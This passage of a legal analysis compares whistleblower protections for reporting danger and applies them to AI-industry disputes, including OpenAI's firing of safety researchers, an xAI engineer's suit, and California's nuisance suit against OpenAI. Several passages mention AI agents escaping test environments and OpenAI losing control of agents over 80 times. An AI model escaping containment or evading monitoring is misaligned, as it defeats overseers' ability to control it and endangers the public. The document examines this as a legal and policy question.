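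American federal law is kinder to employees on this point. A federal employee has to show only that the disclosure was a *contributing factor*, and she can do so by proving that the official knew of it and acted soon afterward. Two weeks is easily soon enough. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. In *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999) the Federal Circuit listed what to weigh:

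- the strength of the agency's evidence for its stated reason
- the officials' motive to retaliate
- how the agency treats similar employees who have not blown the whistle

Congress applied the same burdens to the contractor statutes.

| Law | What the employee must show | What the employer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| UK, dismissal of an employee | the disclosure was the only or main reason (with enough service, the employer must prove its reason) | the main reason was something else |
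| UK, other punishment, or any worker who is not an employee | the disclosure had more than a trivial influence | it acted entirely, or almost entirely, for another reason |
| US federal and contractor statutes | the disclosure contributed to the decision | clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway |
| New York § 740 | the employer retaliated because of the report | it acted on other grounds |
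| Illinois | the employer retaliated because of the report | it acted *solely* on other grounds |

The word "solely" could matter a good deal in Illinois. An employer that was tired of both the employee's lateness and her warnings has a weak defense there but a better one in New York.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

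Balesni had spent the summer arguing that AI companies should agree not to build models that reason without leaving a record people can read. He says he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that, after OpenAI authorized the conversation, he told a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, a version of it that left out company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, another nonprofit, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired the same Redwood researcher to help, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

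On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with the Redwood researcher to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. The Redwood researcher denies giving confidential information to *The Information*.

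#### The two accounts

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It called the matter a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

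The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and that the company has not told them in writing what they mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak says the company objected to the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and had reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

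These accounts conflict on facts that no court has examined, including whether any of the three disclosed a secret.

#### What they would have to show

Any claim under a danger-based law would need a report of danger, and it isn't obvious which report that would be. The researchers say they raised concerns inside OpenAI that new designs could make models harder to understand or control. In Britain they would have to connect those concerns to somebody's health or safety. Under the contractor statutes, the company could call them a general objection to a research direction, like the criticism of the Environmental Protection Agency that Congress did not mean to protect. That argument would be harder to make about messages that named a particular model and its missing safeguard.

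Two OpenAI employees gave a warning that fits the statutes more easily. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, they told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. They were reporting a present fault in identifiable tests to people who could correct it.

Protection depends just as much on who receives the report. OpenAI executives are suitable recipients in Britain, and probably under the contractor statutes if they were responsible for dealing with the problem. None of the American lists of recipients includes an outside nonprofit. In Britain, Balesni's conversation could count as a report to the employer if OpenAI authorized it as part of a procedure for raising concerns. A one-off permission may not be a "procedure", in which case he would need section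 43G. His earlier discussions inside the company could help him under that section if he had given the same information in them.

If the three researchers did work in Britain and made a protected disclosure to the nonprofit, OpenAI could not rely on a confidentiality clause to forbid it. OpenAI could still argue, citing *Bolton School* and *Kong*, that it had dismissed them for something separate, such as using an unapproved app. Any evidence that it had tolerated the same conduct from other staff would weaken that argument.

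If the researchers first showed that they had made a protected report and that it contributed to the decision, the contractor statutes would require OpenAI to prove its reason by clear and convincing evidence. The central evidence would then be the findings of the internal investigation and how OpenAI had treated other people who used Signal with outsiders. The researchers could point to the different explanations they say they received. OpenAI could answer that the explanations differed because the three had broken different rules.

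Most of OpenAI's staff work in California, where Labor Code § 1102.5 does not protect a report of danger alone. A researcher there who reports internally could try to rely on SB 53, which protects some reports of danger, if she is a covered employee and can show a catastrophic risk.

#### Since the dismissals

None of the three appears to have filed a claim over the dismissals. That is weak evidence about the merits, because an employee has three years to complain under the contractor statutes and two years to sue under New York's § 740. British deadlines are much shorter. An employee who wants a tribunal to continue her employment until the hearing must apply within seven days.

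On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why doing so justified dismissal. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

The researchers had asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Under one such rule, Anthropic lets employees share information with METR's embedded staff, except for some categories such as model architectures. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on the blog thezvi, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms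 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Those conversations could include reports of danger. A London employee who describes a fault to an embedded evaluator may be using a procedure that her employer has authorized, in which case the Act treats it as a report to the employer. A colleague in San Francisco who told the evaluator the same thing could have no protection under the contractor statutes, because the evaluator is neither a listed official nor an employee of the company. The colleague would be safer if she also sent the facts to the person at OpenAI responsible for investigating them.

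## What safety regulation still adds when no breach is required

An employee who relies on a danger-based law does not have to name a rule that her employer broke. Regulatory density, the number of specific safety rules in an industry, therefore has little effect on whether the law covers her report. But the rules still make her case easier or harder to prove, and they affect whether anyone removes the danger.

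### One complaint under four kinds of law

Catherine Coward had worked for eight years as a psychiatric nurse at a Georgia hospital when a patient on her ward attempted suicide. Coward told her supervisor that the attempt had been possible only because of severe understaffing, and the hospital fired her. She lost her whistleblower claim because no Georgia law made understaffing illegal, according to *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026), a law student's article on dismissal law.

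California does regulate staffing. A psychiatric ward there may have no more than six patients per nurse, so a nurse with nine patients who made Coward's complaint would be reporting a violation. The table shows what a nurse dismissed after making this complaint would have to prove under different whistleblower laws, with and without a staffing rule.

| | Many safety rules | Few safety rules |
|---|---|---|
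| **Violation-based law** | she reasonably believed that the ward broke the staffing rule | she reasonably believed that understaffing broke some more general law, which Coward could not show |
| **Danger-based law** | she reasonably believed that patients were in danger, and can cite the staffing rule as evidence | she reasonably believed that patients were in danger, and must explain from her own knowledge why nine patients are too many |

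In all four cells she must also show that she told a suitable recipient and that the report led to her dismissal.

The staffing rule can decide the nurse's case under a violation-based law, but under a danger-based law it only reduces how much she has to explain. Without it, she could still win by describing the observation rounds that staff missed and the incidents that followed. Most reports about AI belong in the right-hand column, where changing the whistleblower law makes the most difference.

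Danger-based protection is also useful in heavily regulated industries such as aviation, because no set of rules covers every hazard. In *Owens v. Delta Airlines* (2025), a flight attendant had an allergic reaction to a new uniform but had no violation to report. She sued under New York's danger clause after Delta fired her. According to Ali, the judge let the claim go forward, partly because Delta knew the uniform had affected many other flight attendants.

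Legislatures seem to have understood this, since they have protected reports of danger in industries that already had detailed rules. The federal railroad statute protects good-faith reports of "a hazardous safety or security condition" as well as reports of violations. California protects hospital staff who complain about patient safety, whether or not they allege a breach, though it does not protect most private employees for reporting danger alone.

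### How rules help someone who reports danger

#### Evidence that the belief was reasonable

A safety rule often sets a limit that somebody has already justified. British regulations limit asbestos in workplace air to 0.1 fibers per cubic centimeter, averaged over four hours, so a worker who measures 0.5 does not have to explain to a tribunal how much asbestos is dangerous. The evaluator whose AI agents escaped in 3 of 20 rehearsals has no such limit to cite, so she must persuade the court that 15 percent is too high.

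A number can help a whistleblower even if it is not law. When Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, won protection for her remark about traffic accidents, it helped that she could contrast the two officers on patrol with a recommended four. A published technical standard for containing AI agents could help the evaluator in much the same way, even if no company had to follow it.

Safety rules can also count against an employee who reports a danger. Suppose a regulation allowed agents to escape in up to 1 percent of rehearsals. The evaluator's 15 percent would be far above the limit, but a company with a rate of 0.5 percent could answer a similar warning by saying it had complied, even though it should expect about 10 escapes in 2,000 planned runs. A weak rule could leave an employee who reported that risk worse off than no rule, because she would have to explain why the permitted rate was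 unsafe at that scale.

#### An answer to "this is a policy disagreement"

For federal staff, the exclusion for policy disagreements covers only decisions that *lawfully* exercise discretion. If a regulation requires weekly inspections of poultry plants, an agency has no discretion to switch to monthly ones, so an inspector who objects is doing more than disagreeing with policy. Without the regulation, she would need evidence of danger, such as contaminated birds.

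The same applies, less formally, to a private company. Managers can describe the open network connection as a reasonable trade-off between speed and caution, but they could not easily do so if the law required them to close it.

#### Records

An employee who reports danger needs facts, and the company usually controls them. Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed in September 2025, says the company took his laptop and cut off his access to its systems on the evening of his dismissal. An employee in his position can ask a court to order the company to produce documents, but the company may never have written down the facts the employee needs.

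Rules that require records can give a dismissed employee documents to compare with her warning. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These documents would not help much in the evaluator's case, because an open connection that nobody has yet misused is probably not an incident.

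#### Somebody who can act

A danger-based law can save the evaluator's job while the company's agents continue to run on the faulty network. She needs to reach somebody with the power to stop the tests.

A regulator does not need many detailed rules to have the power to stop dangerous work. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a British inspector who thinks that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can order it to stop, even if nobody has broken a specific regulation. Workers have a right to report danger, and this power lets the inspector act on their reports. However, an inspector may know too little about AI agents to use the power on them, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States understands the tests but cannot order a company to stop them.

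In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommend a secure government office or hotline for reports about AI. They argue that protecting whistleblowers is not enough, because officials may ignore or underuse a report unless the government decides in advance who will read it, pass it on and act on it. Such an office would be worth having even before a legislature agreed on any safety rules, but without the power to do more than write letters, it could do little about a grave danger.

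### The xAI engineer's lawsuit

Where no law protects reports of danger alone, an employee has to argue that the danger also breaks the law. Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows how awkward this can be.

The events described here are Kim's allegations in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), the complaint his lawyers filed on 9 June. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. From December 2024 he complained that the company was neglecting safety. In January 2025 he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and in July he proposed testing Grok better and training it to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied how Grok treated different racial groups, and in August he sent the legal department a report concluding that it discriminated. His supervisor,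 the co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless". Ba dismissed Kim on 15 September, the week Kim planned to present his work to the company's leaders.

Kim brings five claims. Two are for retaliation, under Labor Code § 1102.5(b) and under § 98.6(a), which also protects anyone whom § 1102.5 protects. The other three are for dismissal in violation of public policy, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith in his employment contract. The retaliation claims require him to have had reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting violations of law, so his lawyers connect each concern to a statute.

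| What Kim says he reported | Law he connects it to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grok could help users make bombs or biological weapons | 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), a federal crime of giving out such information | the company must *know* that the recipient intends a violent crime |
| Grok discriminates by race | California Government Code § 11549.63 | it says what "should" happen with AI and does not clearly forbid anything |
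| xAI presented Grok as safe and unbiased when it was not | California's consumer protection and unfair competition laws | it depends on what xAI told the public |

The weapons concern is probably the gravest, but the criminal statute is a poor fit for it. Kim alleges that xAI "knew or had reason to know" that some users intended violence, which is a looser test than the statute's. A company that carelessly releases a chatbot may have no particular user in mind. Kim does not have to prove that a crime took place, but a court could fairly ask why he thought one had.

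Under New York's § 740, he could have argued simply that a chatbot that will explain how to make anthrax is a substantial and specific danger. He still might have lost, because some of his complaints were about how much money and staff xAI gave to safety, which a court could call a policy disagreement. His July proposals were more specific, and his case would be stronger if he had shown his managers examples of Grok giving this kind of help.

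Kim also could not rely on SB 53, because it was not yet in force when he was dismissed. He does not bring a claim under the federal contractor statutes either, though he has until September 2028 to complain under them. He would have to show that xAI's Defense Department award made it a contractor, and that he had told someone responsible for dealing with misconduct. His report to the legal department might help with the second point, but it concerned discrimination, not weapons.

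### The dismissal tort

Kim's third claim uses a judge-made rule that lets employees in most American states sue over a dismissal that offends a clear public policy. Ali traces the rule to a 1959 California case, *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters*, in which a union fired an employee who refused to lie to a committee of the state legislature.

In principle this tort, or civil wrong, could protect people who report lawful dangers. In Ohio, Barbara Blackburn and Heather Esposito told their employer, a dental practice, that a dentist was coming to work hungover and had injured a patient. Their claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because they had not reported a crime, but a court allowed their public policy claim to go to trial.

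Other courts demand a much clearer source for the policy. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that colleagues were cutting communication lines to earn overtime repairing them. He alleged that somebody had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down. Deliberately damaging the lines was a crime, but the state's highest court ruled against him in 2023 because it thought the criminal statute protected property and did not establish a substantial public policy. An AI evaluator who cannot point to any statute would have little chance in such a court.

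Ohio and West Virginia both use what Ali calls the minority test, which should be the more generous. Courts consider whether a clear public policy exists, whether dismissals like this one would endanger that policy, whether the employee's conduct caused the dismissal, and whether the employer had an overriding justification. The two states' different results suggest that the choice of test matters less than how clear judges expect the policy to be.

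Washington's courts have been the most willing to infer a public policy. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), a driver broke a strict company rule by leaving his armored truck to rescue a woman from a man with a knife. The state Supreme Court held that his dismissal violated a public policy of protecting human life. It inferred the policy from laws unrelated to employment, such as the right to kill in self-defense. In *Danny v. Laidlaw Transit Services* (2008), the court relied partly on *Gardner* when it recognized a policy against domestic violence, even though the dismissed employee was not in immediate danger.

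Ali would extend this reasoning to every internal report about public health or safety. An employee would have to show that she reported a reasonable concern connected to the employer's business and that the report caused her dismissal. The employer could still win by proving an overriding justification. In effect, judges would be protecting reports of danger without requiring that the danger be serious. The protection would cover the evaluator's memo to her manager but not her letter to the government.

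The proposal would require courts to go well beyond *Gardner*, which concerned a hostage with a knife at her throat, and protect reports of a fault in a test network. Judges who already worry about taking over the legislature's job are unlikely to do this, and Georgia does not recognize the tort at all.

In California, where Kim is suing, the policy must come from a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation that implements one. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector complained that his company was shipping defective aircraft parts. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation regulations supplied the policy. An inspector of AI models would have much less to cite, so in California the tort mostly has the same problem, that protection depends on how heavily a field is regulated.

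### California's suit against OpenAI

Very broad duties might solve the problem more easily than detailed rules. If a general law makes dangerous testing illegal, an employee who reports dangerous testing is reporting a violation.

California makes an argument of this kind about OpenAI in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the state's Attorney General filed on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'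 Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California is seeking court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

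If the San Francisco evaluator sends her memo after the state files its suit, she can say that she reported a public nuisance and that the state's attorney general reads the law as she does. That should make it easier for her to show reasonable cause under § 1102.5. An engineer who sent a similar memo in June, before the suit, could have relied on the same statutes, but she would have had to come up with the nuisance theory herself.

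The theory is still risky to depend on. In California, a public nuisance must interfere with the public's rights substantially and unreasonably, which usually means the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The state argues that unsafe testing fails this test. An employee who relied on nuisance would therefore have to show a serious danger, as she would under New York's law, and also defend a view about the value of AI research.

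Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Florida has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on a nuisance theory, an approach that The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls unusual.

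The part of California's case about misleading statements is more useful to employees. If a company tells the public that it tests its models in sealed environments, an evaluator who knows about an open connection can report a possible fraud without proving any danger. But this works only if the company has made a public claim about its testing, since otherwise employees have no false statement to report.

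If the state won, § 1102.5 would come fairly close to a danger-based law for unsafe testing. A win would also weaken the main argument for violation-based protection, that employers can know in advance what the law covers, because "unfair" and "unreasonable" are no more precise than "substantial and specific danger". A legislature willing to accept that much uncertainty might as well protect reports of danger directly, so that employees don't have to argue about nuisance.

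Whatever the outcome, one practical benefit is that SB 53 permits covered employees to report a danger to the Attorney General, who can go to court about it. He has encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Breaches of a company's own safety framework

AI developers publish safety frameworks that say how they will test models and what they will do if the tests find a danger. A law could protect employees who report that the company is not following its framework. This is attractive because it gives courts a written standard in an industry with few rules, and the company already knows the standard because it wrote it.

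Bullock and Arnold read an early draft of the report by California's expert working group as suggesting that employees who report lawful risks should be protected only if the conduct violates company policy. They objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

Suppose one lab promises to spend six weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and another promises only "appropriate" testing. Both release a model after two weeks. Staff at the first lab could report a breach, but staff at the second would have to argue that two weeks was not appropriate. The first lab's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less. Employees would then have the weakest protection at the companies that promised the least.

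The objection is strong if the law protects staff who report a lawful danger only when the lab has breached its framework. It is weaker if the law also protects reports of danger without a breach. Staff at the second lab could then report that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, even if the lab had not broken its vague promise. The careful lab would still face slightly more legal risk than the careless one, because its staff could also report a missed test that turned out to be harmless.

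SB 53 also reduces this incentive by requiring the largest developers to publish frameworks that cover certain topics, although they still have a good deal of freedom over how strict their commitments are.

The best solution is probably to treat a lab's safety framework as evidence of danger, not as a condition of protection. If a lab wrote that a model with certain skills must never run without monitoring, an employee who saw it run that way could cite that rule to show that her alarm was reasonable. American courts generally treat company safety rules similarly in negligence cases, as evidence of what care was reasonable. This approach also gives companies a small reason to write less in their frameworks, but customers, insurers and regulators give them reasons to write more.

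### Employers' objections to danger-based laws

Employers' first objection is that nobody can say exactly what counts as a danger. In *Birthisel v. Tri-Cities Health Services* (1992), West Virginia's highest court said that employers should not face liability under a standard "too general to provide any specific guidance". The court in Jarrell's case followed that decision. A company that wants to dismiss a poor performer who once complained about safety may have to pay lawyers to find out whether the dismissal is legal.

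This is a real drawback, but employers already work under similar standards. Negligence law requires them to take reasonable care without listing what that involves. Britain has protected reports of danger since 1999. A company can usually avoid the question of whether a danger counts by addressing the complaint on its merits and keeping good records of poor performance. Legislatures could help by giving examples of dangers that do and do not count. SB 53's list of model behaviors does this for AI, though it excludes the chatbot that worsens delusions.

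Companies also worry that reports will expose trade secrets, though they have little reason to worry when an employee tells her own manager. The government office that Bullock and Arnold propose would assure companies that officials will handle the information in outside reports securely. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

Secrecy is also one of the main reasons to protect whistleblowers. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sonia Katyal argues that intellectual property law hides AI systems from outside scrutiny and that whistleblower protection could help restore some accountability. She is writing about discrimination, but the argument applies at least as well to dangerous capabilities, which outsiders may not discover until somebody uses them.

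The third objection is that employees will recast ordinary disputes as safety reports. An engineer who expects a bad performance review could write a memo about danger and then blame the review on the memo. Some successful claims concern ordinary problems, such as Owens's uniform. After 1998, British workers brought whistleblowing claims over their own contracts until Parliament added the public interest test.

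Violation-based laws have the same weakness. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of any local, state or federal rule, however trivial, so an engineer looking for protection could report a missed rest break. The rules on causation are the better safeguard under either kind of law. An employer that had recorded its concerns about the engineer before receiving the memo should be able to show that it would have acted anyway, even under the "clear and convincing" standard. An employer without such a record will find that harder to prove, which is probably appropriate.

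Success rates for danger claims would help show how serious this objection is, but the main official statistics do not report them separately. The Ministry of Justice's figures for British employment tribunals put all whistleblowing claims in one category, whatever the worker reported. The Merit Systems Protection Board counts federal whistleblower appeals by outcome, not by the type of wrongdoing or danger. A researcher could read the decisions one by one, but would have to leave out the many claims that combine danger with law-breaking.
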